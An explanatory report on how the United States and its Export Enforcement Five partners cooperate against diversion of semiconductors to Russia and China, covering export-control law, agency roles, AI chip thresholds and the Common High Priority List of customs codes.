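# Allied export enforcement partnerships against semiconductor diversion

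## What semiconductor diversion is and why one country cannot police it alone

Semiconductor diversion is the movement of chips, or of machines that contain them, to a destination, user or use that export rules forbid. It usually runs through a third country, where a company buys the chips, supposedly for itself or local customers, and then sends them to someone the original seller could not lawfully supply. The government that made the rule often learns of this late, if at all, because the resale happens in another country. Governments that restrict chip exports have therefore come to rely on each other's officials, and some have formalized their cooperation. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand did so in June 2023, as BIS announced in *Five Eyes Partners Agree to Formalize Cooperation on Export Control Enforcement* (2023).

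### The basic terms

An export control is a legal restriction on sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Few are complete bans. More often, the seller must first get a licence for the transaction, which the authorities can refuse or grant with conditions. Most chip controls are part of the rules on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers and enforces these rules, which are set out in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *What is a reexport?* explains to companies outside the country that whether a sale requires a licence depends on the item's classification, its ultimate destination, who will use it and for what. The classification is a code, called the export control classification number (ECCN), based on what the item can technically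 do. Goods that fall under the regulations but are not on the control list are labelled EAR99. This large class includes widely traded consumer and industrial products, many of which can go to most places without a licence.

A re-export is a shipment between two countries of goods that originally came from a third. The United States claims authority over many of these. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the reach of the regulations, that authority covers American-made goods wherever they are, foreign-made goods in which controlled American content exceeds a set share of the value (generally 25 percent, or 10 percent for a few destinations), and certain goods that foreign factories produce with American technology or equipment. This last category is how US rules reach advanced chips that have never been on US soil. The rules can also cover a sale between two companies in the same foreign country,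 called an "in-country transfer", if it changes the end user or the end use. Not every such sale needs a licence, but BIS considers itself entitled to require one.

Transshipment is unloading goods in one country on their way to another, typically into a bonded warehouse or free trade zone, where they do not clear customs. Diversion, as BIS (2012) defined it in a booklet for exporters, occurs when an item meant for an authorised user and use goes to an unauthorised one.

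### What diversion is not

Transshipment is easy to mistake for diversion because both involve a stop in a third country. The booklet gives the example of American goods bound for France that change ships in the United Kingdom, which is legally an export to France. BIS describes transshipment as a routine and growing part of legitimate trade. Large ports attract diverters because of their size, location and many intermediaries, and officials struggle to search cargo without delaying the lawful bulk of it. But a route through a busy hub is weak evidence of diversion, so an investigator has to show where the goods went afterwards.

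A manufacturer that sells an uncontrolled (EAR99) component to an electronics wholesaler abroad usually needs no permission, and the wholesaler breaks no rule by supplying a local appliance factory. If the same type of chip is later found in a missile, that alone does not show that the manufacturer broke the law, because the chip may have changed hands several times or reached Russia before the restrictions existed. The offence is the particular sale that sent it to a forbidden destination or user. Even an EAR99 part can need a licence for such a sale, since most restrictions on named parties apply to every item under the regulations.

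A company in China can rent time on chips in a data centre abroad without any goods being shipped. In an advisory opinion of January 2009, which it revisited in a later letter, BIS concluded that a provider of computing capacity falls outside the export rules because it ships nothing to the user. As a result, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, buyers who may not import the chips can still use the same computing performance remotely. A rule of November 2026, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), narrows the gap by requiring a licence to supply chips to data centres that rent out computing power on a large scale to Chinese companies. Shipping papers and customs declarations do not show who is logged in to a server, so rental requires different evidence from smuggling.

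### Russia's weapons makers and China's AI developers

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, procurement agents have been obtaining ordinary chips for Russian weapons makers through third countries. The G7's 2024 guidance for companies, *Preventing Russian Export Control and Sanctions Evasion*, puts integrated circuits in the top tier of goods that Russia seeks. Precision-guided weapons need them, Russia lacks domestic production, and few manufacturers make them. Components on the G7 list have either been found in Russian weapons on the battlefield or are needed to build Russian equipment. In March 2022, Russia legalised "parallel imports", foreign goods brought in without the trademark holder's consent.

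The trade in AI chips to China has a different legal basis. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced processors since October 2022. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) justifies the restrictions on the grounds that China uses such chips to speed up military decision-making and to improve the design and testing of weapons, including nuclear weapons. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell China the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but an unlicensed sale is still an offence.

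The licence requirement also applies to a Chinese firm's subsidiaries in other countries, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A server can therefore be diverted without entering China.

The two trades differ most obviously in price. A simple microcontroller may cost a few dollars, while an advanced AI processor may cost tens of thousands. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged the owner of a single technology company over servers worth more than $300 million. Sums like that give smugglers a strong motive, but AI servers are also easier to look for because they need space, cooling and a great deal of electricity. BIS advises suppliers to ask whether the data centre on the order has these.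 Cheap chips are harder to find because a carton of them fits on a shelf and travels among vast numbers of similar, lawful cartons.

The number of sellers differs too. Many manufacturers make the everyday parts that Russia wants, and many wholesalers stock them. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, so a government has few firms to question at the top of the supply chain. But Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner (2026) in the interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. The interview's introduction includes one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

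For cooperation between governments, the most important difference between the Russia controls and the AI-chip limits is which other countries have adopted them. The G7 coordinated its restrictions on Russia with the Global Export Control Coalition, whose 39 members adopted substantially similar ones, so a customs officer in Canada or Japan who stops a consignment for Russia is enforcing their own country's law. The AI-chip limits are American rules that reach foreign-made chips through American jurisdiction, and no coalition of that breadth has adopted them. An allied officer who stops a server on its way to China may be helping the United States voluntarily, with no clear domestic offence to investigate. So although AI chips are probably easier to trace than the goods diverted to Russia, it is probably harder to get another country to act on them.

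### One shipment, step by step

In a simplified case of diversion, a chip maker sells chips to a distributor in the United States, the distributor sells them to a trading company in a transit country, and the trading company supplies a buyer who is not allowed to have them.

The sale from maker to distributor produces a contract, an invoice and a record of the chip's classification. If both companies are in the same country, there is no customs declaration, and officials see the papers only when they ask for them. American investigators can request them under American law. But with AI chips, even this early stage often takes place abroad, because the factories are mostly outside the United States. Feldgoise gives the factories' location as a reason why American law enforcement has such difficulty detecting or stopping diversion. The manufacturing country's customs service may then hold the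 first export declaration.

The distributor's shipment to the trading company creates more paperwork. The distributor or its freight forwarder files a declaration in the Automated Export System, the US government's electronic record of exports. The carrier issues a bill of lading for sea freight or an air waybill for air freight. If the sale needs a licence, BIS also has the application, and a careful seller will have asked for a signed certification that names the purchaser, any intermediate consignee who handles the goods in transit, the ultimate consignee and the end user. US officials can obtain all of these records, but much of the information in them depends on what the buyer chose to tell the seller.

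When the goods arrive, the trading company or its agent gives the transit country's customs service an import declaration. This includes an HS code, a six-digit number that countries share for describing goods. Other offices in that country hold the company's registration and tax records, and its bank has the payment records. The G7 lists a change in a consignment's HS code between export and import as one of its warning signs, but noticing the change requires comparing the export and import declarations, which different governments hold. Goods that stop in a free trade zone may not clear customs at all, and then even the transit state may have to ask the carrier and the warehouse for information.

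The trading company then sells the goods to the forbidden buyer. The sale produces a new invoice and, if the goods travel on, a new transport document and perhaps an export declaration, which goes to the transit country's customs service, not to Washington. Under US law this is a re-export, and the trader should have applied to BIS for a licence. A trader who intends to break the rule does not apply, so BIS receives nothing. If the buyer has premises in the transit country, the goods cross no further border, and the only evidence is delivery records and what is or is not in the building.

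Officials in the buyer's country can see the goods come in, but they have no reason to tell anyone. Russian law also restricts what they can disclose. According to the G7 guidance, Russia's list of state secrets has since 2014 included information on trade in controlled dual-use products if its early release could harm national security.

### Why the exporting state needs the transit state

Congress has authorised BIS to investigate abroad, to require information, and to check buyers both before a licence is granted and after the goods arrive. But BIS officials must follow the host country's law as far as possible, and they cannot force open a warehouse in a foreign port or arrest its owner. The local police can do so if local law gives them grounds. Those grounds may be missing, because a sale that violates American rules can be legal where it took place, even though the trader must comply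 with both countries' export rules.

A large exporting country can do some enforcement alone, and the United States has had some success. It can prosecute people on its own territory, as it is doing in the $300 million case, where the Department of Justice announced the arrest of a man whose company was in California's San Gabriel Valley. It can also cut a foreign offender off from American goods. That threat matters to an established manufacturer that needs American parts next year, but much less to a company set up for a handful of shipments. The G7 warns exporters about such customers, which export once and then disappear from trade. By the time BIS has identified and penalised such a company, the people behind it may be trading under another name.

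Feldgoise considers complete prevention impossible and describes the goal as detecting and disrupting large smuggling rings. Even that requires finding the people who run the trading companies. To find them, an investigator needs bank records, company files, access to the warehouse and someone to question. The exporting state has the legal interest because the sale broke its rule, but the records, premises and suspects are in the transit state.

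## The Export Enforcement Five: members, commitments and record

The Export Enforcement Five (E5) is an arrangement among the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand to help each other enforce their export controls. Their delegations agreed to it in Ottawa in the last week of June 2023, and BIS announced it on 28 June. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US, Allies Launch Export Enforcement Coordination Effort, Hoping for More Penalties* (2023), BIS's Office of Export Enforcement had been working on the plan for months, and the five governments were already sharing some information.

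The members promised to exchange information about export control violations, including trends in illicit buyers' methods. They also promised to foster joint investigations, in which officials from several countries work on one case, and coordinated enforcement actions, in which each country uses its own powers against the same network. The remaining commitment concerns partnerships with companies, which the governments called a key part of countering diversion. Exporters often see a suspicious order before any official does.

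Matthew Axelrod, then the senior BIS official for enforcement, said he hoped for more "detentions, penalties, and public identification of diversionary actors" in each of the five countries. An outsider could in principle count these, but nobody has to publish the figures. The announcement, a short press release, mentions no treaty, secretariat, budget or reporting duty, nor do the group's later public statements. They also contain no procedure for admitting a sixth member or settling a disagreement over a case.

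On the public evidence, the E5 is a political commitment that each country carries out with its existing staff and powers, although the governments may have agreed confidential terms. An Australian officer gains no authority over a Canadian warehouse, and a member that declines to open an investigation breaks no published obligation. This made the partnership quick to set up, since no parliament had to approve it, but also makes it easy for members to neglect.

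### Who does what in each country

The E5's statements list countries and not agencies. In each country, several bodies may have to deal with the same suspicious shipment.

| Country | Licenses dual-use exports | Inspects at the border | Administers sanctions | Investigates and prosecutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | BIS | Customs and Border Protection | Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) | BIS, FBI and Homeland Security Investigations investigate; the Department of Justice prosecutes |
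| United Kingdom | Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) | Border Force, with the tax and customs authority HMRC | Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) for finance; Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation (OTSI) for trade | HMRC and the National Crime Agency investigate; the Crown Prosecution Service prosecutes in England and Wales |
| Canada | Global Affairs Canada | Canada Border Services Agency | Global Affairs Canada | The border agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police investigate; the Public Prosecution Service prosecutes |
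| Australia | Defence Export Controls | Australian Border Force | Australian Sanctions Office | Border Force and the Federal Police investigate; the Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions prosecutes |
| New Zealand | Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT) | New Zealand Customs Service | MFAT | Customs investigates; Crown prosecutors take serious cases |

BIS is unusual among the five because it issues licences, employs its own criminal investigators and can fine companies without going through a criminal court. Elsewhere the licensing office generally has to pass a suspected crime to customs or the police. *The DSGL* (de Ceuninck van Capelle and Khan, 2026), written by two officials at Australia's Defence Export Controls, describes an office that assesses applications, issues permits and audits compliance. In Canada, Global Affairs handles the permits while the border agency and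 the Mounted Police enforce the rules (Canada Gazette, *Order Amending the Export Control List*, 2026). New Zealand's foreign ministry grants licences under a customs statute (Global Sanctions, *New Zealand opens consultations on export control reform*, 2025).

Suppose BIS learns that a trading company in Toronto is about to send American chips to a front company abroad. Global Affairs can say whether the company has a permit, but the border agency has to find and hold the shipment. The police may want to let it go ahead so they can follow it. A prosecutor will later ask how the tip reached Canada and whether it can be used in court. If BIS calls only the office it knows best, the goods may have left before the message reaches someone who can stop them.

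The same shipment can also fall under different bodies of law. The American ban on sending ordinary chips to Russia is an export control run by BIS. The British ban is part of the UK's Russia sanctions, so a BIS official's counterpart in such a case may be outside the licensing unit. British responsibilities have also been shifting. Mondaq's *UK Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) mentions an expanded licensing remit for OTSI, and Osborne Clarke's *Sanctions and export control* (2026) reports National Crime Agency charges for a breach of Russia sanctions. Much of the E5's practical value probably comes from having one recurring meeting that all the relevant agencies can attend.

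The members' enforcement habits also differ. Amy McDonnell, a defence industry specialist at PwC in Canberra, told WorldECR's *Five Eyes enforcement agreement 'huge for Australian defence sector'* (2023) that Australia's regulator had traditionally relied on information and awareness campaigns, while strict enforcement "took a back seat". She expected the partnership to change this. Two years later, New Zealand was still considering its basic enforcement tools. MFAT's *Strengthening New Zealand's Export Controls Regime*, a discussion document open for comment until January 2026, proposed introducing graduated warnings and penalties. Officials with few options between a warning and a criminal trial may let smaller violations go, even when their allies provide good information.

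### What the group has done in public

The E5 published its first joint guidance on 26 September 2023, three months after the Ottawa meeting. According to a BIS press release that day, the guidance was meant to help companies and universities keep high-priority goods away from Russia. It combined a shared list of components with warning signs of evasion, so an exporter with offices in London and Toronto could train staff in both from one document. Publishing advice is the easiest of the founding commitments to keep, however, because governments can do it without sharing their case files.

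The second annual conference took place in Washington on 17 and 18 September 2024. In their joint statement, the Export Enforcement Five (2024) reported that exchanging information on "mutual targets and technologies of interest" had helped them intercept and seize goods that, in their assessment, Russia or Russian front companies were buying for the military. They also said that they told each other about new sanctions designations and Entity List additions, and were harmonising their control lists.

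In an accompanying release, *'Export Enforcement Five' Governments Reaffirm Commitment to Robust Export Control Enforcement* (2024), BIS said the members had pledged to share more enforcement information, help each other build capacity, give industry more guidance, and expand joint investigations that could lead to penalties. The last pledge is more specific than the one made in Ottawa, where the delegations spoke only of fostering such investigations.

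The partnership plausibly led to seizures, but the governments gave no number, value, port or case name, so outsiders cannot tell how many would have happened without it. *Export Enforcement*, BIS's review for 2024, lists guilty pleas by a Canadian and a Russian-Canadian who had helped send drone and missile components to sanctioned parties in Russia. These are the kind of cross-border cases that the E5 exists for, but BIS does not link them to the group. The review mentions the E5 only as the subject of a conference that BIS hosted.

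There is no public record of any E5 meeting, joint statement or guidance from 2025 or 2026. The partnership may well continue, since investigators have good reasons not to publicise their meetings and can exchange names and shipping data without announcing it. But US priorities have changed since the group began. Axelrod served under President Biden, whose term ended four months after the Washington conference. According to *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), by November 2026 the Commerce Department was emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. That would be consistent with the E5 still working on cases but publishing less advice, though it does not prove this.

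The home affairs, interior and security ministers of the same five countries meet separately as the Five Country Ministerial. In Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026, they discussed hostile states, terrorism, organised crime and the security risks of AI, but their communiqué does not mention export controls or chips (Five Country Ministerial, 2026). The "diversion" they promised to reduce was that of drugs and the chemicals used to make them. The UK government's summary of the 2025 London meeting, *Five Country Ministerial 2025* (2025), does not include export controls among the topics either.

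The Five Country Ministerial (2023) met in Wellington in June 2023, the same week that the export enforcement delegations met in Ottawa. We can learn little about the E5 from the ministerial, because it is a separate channel and most of the agencies that license chips do not answer to home affairs ministers.

### Three groups that people confuse with the E5

The Export Enforcement Five (E5) has the same five members as the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. BIS encouraged confusion between the two by using the Five Eyes name in its first announcement, and the "E5" label came into public use only with the September guidance. Hogan Lovells' *Intelligence sharing alliance to formalize export controls enforcement cooperation efforts* describes the Five Eyes as a broad arrangement for sharing intelligence, to which the governments had now added a commitment on enforcement. An intelligence agency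 may only need to know that a company in a third country supplies a missile factory, whereas an enforcement officer needs grounds to detain a shipment and, if the case goes to trial, evidence that a court will accept.

All of the E5 also belong to the Global Export Control Coalition, the 39-member group behind the restrictions on Russia. The coalition focuses on what the rules are. The E5 focuses on catching people who break them, which is a separate task because a country can adopt the coalition's rules and still inspect few parcels.

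The Wassenaar Arrangement includes Russia, though not China. Its members agree by consensus on lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods, which each government then writes into its own law. One member can therefore block an update. The Canadian government cites the slowness of consensus as one reason it and its partners have begun to coordinate national controls outside the traditional regimes. Wassenaar does not run investigations, and because Russia is a member, allies could hardly use it to discuss which Russian front companies to raid.

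### The case for a small group, and who is missing from it

Naming a suspect to a foreign government is risky because a leak can send the suspect into hiding and expose the source. A group of five has fewer places where a leak can occur, and these five governments have shared secrets for decades. The law firm Baker McKenzie thought that, because of the members' close security relationship, the E5 might affect companies even more than the G7's Enforcement Coordination Mechanism, a larger forum for countering evasion of the Russia sanctions.

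All five countries also have common-law traditions, so an investigator in one will find the others' courts and rules of evidence fairly familiar. Some channels for cooperation already existed. OFAC and OFSI, the American and British financial sanctions offices, had announced an "Enhanced Partnership" in October 2022 and were lending each other staff. In January 2023 BIS said it would place a full-time analyst in Canada, its first such post outside the United States. Baker McKenzie saw this as a possible model for the other three countries and expected BIS, with its long record of vigorous enforcement, to push its partners to do more.

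An obvious objection to the E5 is that most diversion happens outside its member countries. In 2024 BIS put 16 addresses in Hong Kong and Turkey on its Entity List because hundreds of shell companies there had diverted more than $130 million in high-priority items to Russia. For AI chips, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. None of these places belongs to the E5, so even when its members agree on a case, they need local officials to act, for example to open a warehouse in Malaysia.

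The objection is strong, but the group can still hinder a trader in a transit country. If only the United States blacklists a company in Istanbul, the company can try a British or Canadian distributor. When the five tell each other about new designations, each can warn its exporters or impose its own ban, and the company loses several suppliers at once. It can still turn to a seller in Germany or Taiwan, so sharing designations works better for goods that few countries supply.

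The members also have illicit traders of their own, as the Canadian guilty pleas show. The Canadian government worries that exporters elsewhere could use Canada as a transit point to get around their own national laws. It also worries, for commercial reasons, that other governments might block exports of advanced goods to Canada if its controls looked weak.

Admitting the main transit countries would extend the E5 to the places where diverted goods are warehoused, but it would weaken some of the trust that makes the group useful. Officials would hesitate to share a target list with a government if that country's companies, or its politicians' business partners, might be on it. BIS has so far widened its cooperation through separate arrangements. In 2024 it signed bilateral agreements with Australia, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland and set up a network with Japan and South Korea to exchange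 enforcement information. These arrangements cover friendly, technologically advanced countries, leaving other methods to deal with the places where most of the known diversion occurs.

### Has the E5 dealt with AI chips or China?

No public E5 document mentions AI chips or China. When the group began, Axelrod spoke of enforcing the restrictions on Russia and Belarus. The 2023 joint guidance and the 2024 joint statement both concern Russia. The chips that feature in this work are the ordinary integrated circuits that Russian weapons makers need.

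The founding commitments are still broad enough to cover China. The delegations agreed to counter "evasion of export controls, including by restricting Russia's access" to technology, so Russia is only an example. Baker McKenzie and Hogan Lovells expected the cooperation to spread to other destinations. BIS hinted at this in 2024, when it said the E5's activities had laid the basis for "an enduring framework for enforcement of export controls more broadly". But that wording comes from the American release. The statement that all five governments issued the same day has nothing like it, and the other four may have been less willing to suggest publicly that a group set up against Russia might turn to China.

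The members could be privately exchanging information about smuggled AI servers. How much they can do with it depends partly on their own laws.

### How far the members' AI chip controls match

The United States requires a licence for AI chips going to three groups of countries that it treats as security, missile-proliferation or arms-embargo concerns. In November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, it added the five countries that BIS considers diversion risks, with an exception for many buyers headquartered in the United States. The other E5 members are in none of these groups, so an American seller can usually ship AI chips to a customer in London or Sydney without a licence, provided the customer is not Chinese-owned. Sending the same chips on to China would break American law, but the officers at the port are British or Australian and need a domestic rule to hold the cargo for long.

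Britain has had such a rule since 2024. The entry in *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008* covers chips that have a "total processing performance" of at least 6,000 and can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip with two processors, each capable of 200 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, scores 2 × 200 × 16 = 6,400. A companion entry covers computers that contain such chips, so putting them in a server does not avoid the rule.

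The first American rule, issued in October 2022, had the same two-part design but a lower performance threshold of 4,800. Nvidia responded by making chips for China with slower connections, and in October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test. The American rule now covers any chip that scores 4,800 or more, and some lower-scoring chips with high performance for their area.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and so scores 4,992, which is high enough to fall under the American control but not the British one. The H800, which Nvidia built for China, scores far above both thresholds, but its connections are too slow to meet the 2024 British test. The H200 meets both countries' criteria.

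In December 2025, Britain moved the two entries to a new part of its control list to bring Great Britain into line with Northern Ireland, where EU controls apply directly (ECJU, *NTE 2025/30*, 2025). On 3 November 2026, the government laid further regulations before Parliament to update the controls on advanced computing and chip-making equipment. They are planned to take effect on 1 December, subject to parliamentary procedure, according to Mr. Sanctions' repost of the official *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026). The 2024 thresholds therefore show how the British control began but may not match its current form.

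In April 2026, Canada proposed requiring a permit to export the most advanced processors, or computers containing them, anywhere except the United States. The proposal also covers chip-making tools and 3D-printing powders. Canada makes few or none of these goods, and the government expects only 15 extra permit applications in the first year and 22 a year by the tenth. The main purpose therefore seems to be to stop Canada from becoming a gap in other countries' controls. Some Canadian organisations told the government that American firms might face limits on exporting to Canada if it did not adopt matching rules.

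Australia was at a similar stage that spring. De Ceuninck van Capelle and Khan presented new entries for "integrated circuits and GPUs with AI applications", but marked them as still under review. Defence Export Controls' *DSGL Webinar Response to questions* (2026) describes the 2024 list as the one in force. Australian law also has provisions for unlisted goods that may have a military use, but to rely on them an officer has to know something about the buyer, and diverters hide that information.

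New Zealand announced national controls on certain electronics and computers in MFAT's *Update to the New Zealand Strategic Goods List October 2025* (2025), and further controls on materials and electronics in MFAT's *Update to the New Zealand Strategic Goods List, July 2026* (2026). The ministry described both updates as joint efforts with like-minded countries. The announcements give broad categories without performance thresholds, so they do not show how closely New Zealand follows the American definition of an AI chip.

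The five lists are clearly converging, though the E5 may have contributed little to this. The Canadian government says that it negotiated the scope of its proposal with allies and partners, and that the European Commission published matching drafts in September 2025. It expects as many as 40 countries to adopt consistent controls. If they do, about as many countries will control AI chips as belong to the coalition against Russia.

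Members with similar control lists can still have different policies towards China. The British entry applies to every destination, and officials judge applications against general licensing criteria. Canada typically refuses fewer than 1 percent of export permit applications of all kinds. The United States now considers sales of the H200 to China case by case. One member could therefore license a shipment that another would refuse, and the exporter would then have broken no local law that an E5 partner could help to enforce.

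The American rules also reach further than the allied ones, because they still apply when a chip is resold abroad. The allied list entries mainly give officials power over goods leaving their own territory. If someone ships a server from Britain to Malaysia with a false statement about its user, British investigators may have an offence to pursue. They probably have none if an honest Malaysian buyer later resells the server to a Chinese company, and BIS would again need Malaysia's help.

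## The Common High Priority List: how allies agreed which components matter most

The Common High Priority List contains 50 HS codes for goods that Russia needs to build weapons. According to the G7 guidance, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States developed the list. The Export Enforcement Five (E5) adopted it in their joint guidance of September 2023. Three E5 members, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, adopted a list that others had developed. The EU and Japan helped develop it but are not in the E5.

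The restrictions on Russia cover far more goods than anyone can check closely, so exporters and customs officers have to choose which orders and shipments to examine. The Common High Priority List identifies the goods whose diversion would help Russia's weapons makers most.

### From wreckage to customs codes

Officials start with parts recovered from Russian weapons. The European Commission's *List of Common High Priority Items* (2023) names the Kalibr and Kh-101 cruise missiles, the Orlan-10 drone and the Ka-52 helicopter among the systems that use listed goods. Suppose technicians find a microcontroller, a small chip that runs a single device, in a downed Orlan-10. Its markings will usually identify the maker and model, and officials can then work out which HS code an exporter would have declared, which for a microcontroller is 8542.31. The first two digits stand for electrical machinery,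 the first four for electronic integrated circuits, and all six for processors and controllers.

Officials then rank each product code by how important the good is to Russia and how hard it is to replace. BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) and the G7 guidance both put integrated circuits first on these criteria.

The list includes some goods that nobody has found in a weapon, such as lathes. A precisely machined metal part in missile wreckage is evidence that Russia has a machine that can make such parts. The Commission and its partners included these machines, along with equipment for producing and testing circuit boards.

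| Tier | Codes | Examples | Reason for the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Processors and controllers (8542.31), memories (8542.32), amplifiers (8542.33), other integrated circuits (8542.39) | Critical to precision-guided weapons; no Russian production; few makers worldwide |
| 2 | 5 | Communications equipment (8517.62), radio navigation devices (8526.91), tantalum capacitors (8532.21) | Russia may make some but prefers those from the United States and its partners |
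| 3.A | 16 | Transistors, diodes, connectors, digital cameras, computer processing units | Used in Russian weapons, but more suppliers exist |
| 3.B | 9 | Ball bearings, telescopic sights, aircraft parts | Mechanical and other components of weapons |
| 4.A | 11 | Printed circuits, oscilloscopes, chip-making machines | Needed to make and test electronics |
| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled lathes and milling machines | Russia relies heavily on foreign technology to make advanced weapons |

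The order of priority is clearest in tiers 1 and 2. BIS singles out their nine codes, which cover goods that have many commercial uses but also turn up in Russian missiles and drones. The lower tiers are divided partly for readers' convenience. In *Exporting Commercial Goods*, the Export Enforcement Five governments explain that they split tier 3 into electronic and non-electronic goods to make it clearer for different industries. A lathe in tier 4.B may matter more to Russia than a ball bearing in tier 3.B, because a lathe can make parts for years.

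The governments have published their criteria but not the evidence behind each code. Outsiders cannot see how many recovered parts a code represents, or how officials weighed common parts that Russia could replace against rare ones that it could not.

### How the list grew, and when it stopped

On 19 May 2023, BIS issued guidance on the nine codes that now make up tiers 1 and 2. A copy kept by the Hungarian chamber of commerce HBKIK (2023) shows that the EU's first full version had 38 codes and a blunter title, "High-Priority Battlefield Items". Britain first published its list on 30 May, according to the revision history in the UK government's *Russia sanctions common high priority items list* (2023). BIS published a list of 38 codes in July.

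In September 2023 the partners added seven codes, including some for bearings, bringing the total to 45. The E5 published this version, which has the same first three tiers as the current list but lacks the machine tools in tier 4.B. The four developers added those in February 2024.

That was the last change to the codes. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) still counted 50 codes in April 2026 in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a study for the KSE Institute in Kyiv. Britain updated its page in August 2024, but only to add Armenian, Georgian, Kazakh, Uzbek and Mandarin translations to the existing Russian and Turkish ones. The languages suggest that Britain wanted to reach traders and officials in the countries that goods pass through on their way to Russia, as well as its own exporters.

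Each government bans or licenses the listed goods under its own law, because the list itself does not prohibit anything. Those laws also cover more than the list does. The UK government's *Russia Sanctions* (2024) warns businesses that British sanctions cover all 50 codes on the list and extend beyond them. The E5 described its members' measures more loosely, saying that they had either restricted the listed goods or "increased scrutiny" of them.

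HS codes can also have direct legal force. In June 2024, BIS (2024) added 522 six-digit codes to the industrial goods that need a licence for Russia or Belarus. Under such a rule, the customs code and destination are enough to show that the seller needs a licence, whatever the product can do.

### Why the allies used customs codes

An export control classification number (ECCN) describes a product much more precisely than an HS code does. But the ECCN is an American number, and an importer in Kazakhstan has no reason to include it on a customs declaration. Countries share the first six digits of an HS code and add their own after that, mainly for tariffs and statistics. The E5 points out that the HS code appears on commercial invoices, packing slips and air waybills, so a bank clerk or freight forwarder can compare it with the list without knowing anything about electronics.

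Another reason to avoid control numbers was that many of the chips in Russian weapons are too ordinary to have a specific one. American rules classify them as EAR99, a category that also includes office chairs, so a warning to watch for EAR99 goods would be too broad to be useful. BIS says the 50 HS codes include both EAR99 goods and products under 27 named control numbers, from bearings to AI chips.

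Customs codes also suit customs authorities, who do most of the checking. *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026), by the European Court of Auditors, observed that the EU's trade sanctions rely mainly on tools and systems built for these authorities. Customs software already sorts declarations by HS code, so a government can immediately set it to flag 8542.31. Flagging chips above a certain speed would require information that declarations do not contain.

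Although HS codes are convenient, they describe a product's type and give little or no information about its performance. One of the four codes in tier 1 is for "other" integrated circuits, so together the four cover every kind of finished integrated circuit, however simple or powerful.

### A microcontroller, an AI processor and a server

The three products below show what customs codes can and cannot distinguish. The control classifications are likely, but an exporter would confirm them for the exact model. The AI processor has two rows because its customs code depends on whether it ships as a bare chip or on a circuit board.

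| Product | Likely HS code | Place on the list | Likely US control classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap microcontroller | 8542.31 | Tier 1 | EAR99 or 3A991 |
| AI processor, as a bare chip | 8542.31 | Tier 1 | 3A090 |
| AI processor, on an accelerator board | 8473.30 | None | 4A090 |
| Server containing AI chips | 8471.50 | Tier 3.A | 4A090 or 5A992.z |

The list was meant to cover parts like the microcontroller, which may be EAR99 or fall under 3A991, an entry for less sensitive electronics. The microcontroller is in tier 1 because missiles and drones need such chips. But the list is too broad for this product, because manufacturers of washing machines and cars also need these chips and buy them under the same customs code.

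A bare AI processor also belongs under 8542.31. US export rules classify it under 3A090, the main entry for restricted AI chips, but the two products have the same six digits on a customs form. An officer could notice the difference from the AI processor's much higher unit price, if the declared value is accurate.

AI processors often reach buyers already mounted on an accelerator board, a circuit board with its own memory that plugs into a computer. American authorities classify these boards under 8473.30, the code for computer parts and accessories. In *Atlas Power LLC v. United States* (2026), a tariff case at the US Court of International Trade, Judge Wang considered a cryptocurrency-mining board built around a version of Nvidia's GA100, the chip design also used in the A100 AI processor. Customs had originally classified the board under 8473.30, and the importer agreed, but the government's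 lawyers argued for 8543.90, a residual code for parts of electrical machines.

Wang asked whether the board was a part or accessory, whether the machine it served was a computer, and whether this was its main use. The board could not work without a central processor, so it was a part. The government replied that the importer's servers only mined cryptocurrency and so were not freely programmable computers. The government's own expert conceded that the owner could install another operating system on them and use them for something else, and the judge chose 8473.30.

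Neither code is on the Common High Priority List, so the board would have been outside it whichever side had won. Nvidia had disabled several functions on this mining product, so it is an imperfect comparison for an AI accelerator. But the judge based the decision on the board's dependence on a computer, and an AI accelerator board also depends on one. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025) also applied 8473.30. American rulings do not bind other countries' customs services, which could classify the boards differently.

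In March 2026, U.S. Customs and Border Protection, in *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), classified the GB300 NVL72, a rack of AI equipment, under tariff code 8471.50, which puts a complete server back on the list. The rack holds 72 graphics processors, four in each of its 18 trays, and a tray shipped separately has the same code. For U.S. export controls, the server may be classified under 4A090, which covers computers containing restricted AI chips, or 5A992.z, which BIS uses for some servers that have both encryption functions and such chips.

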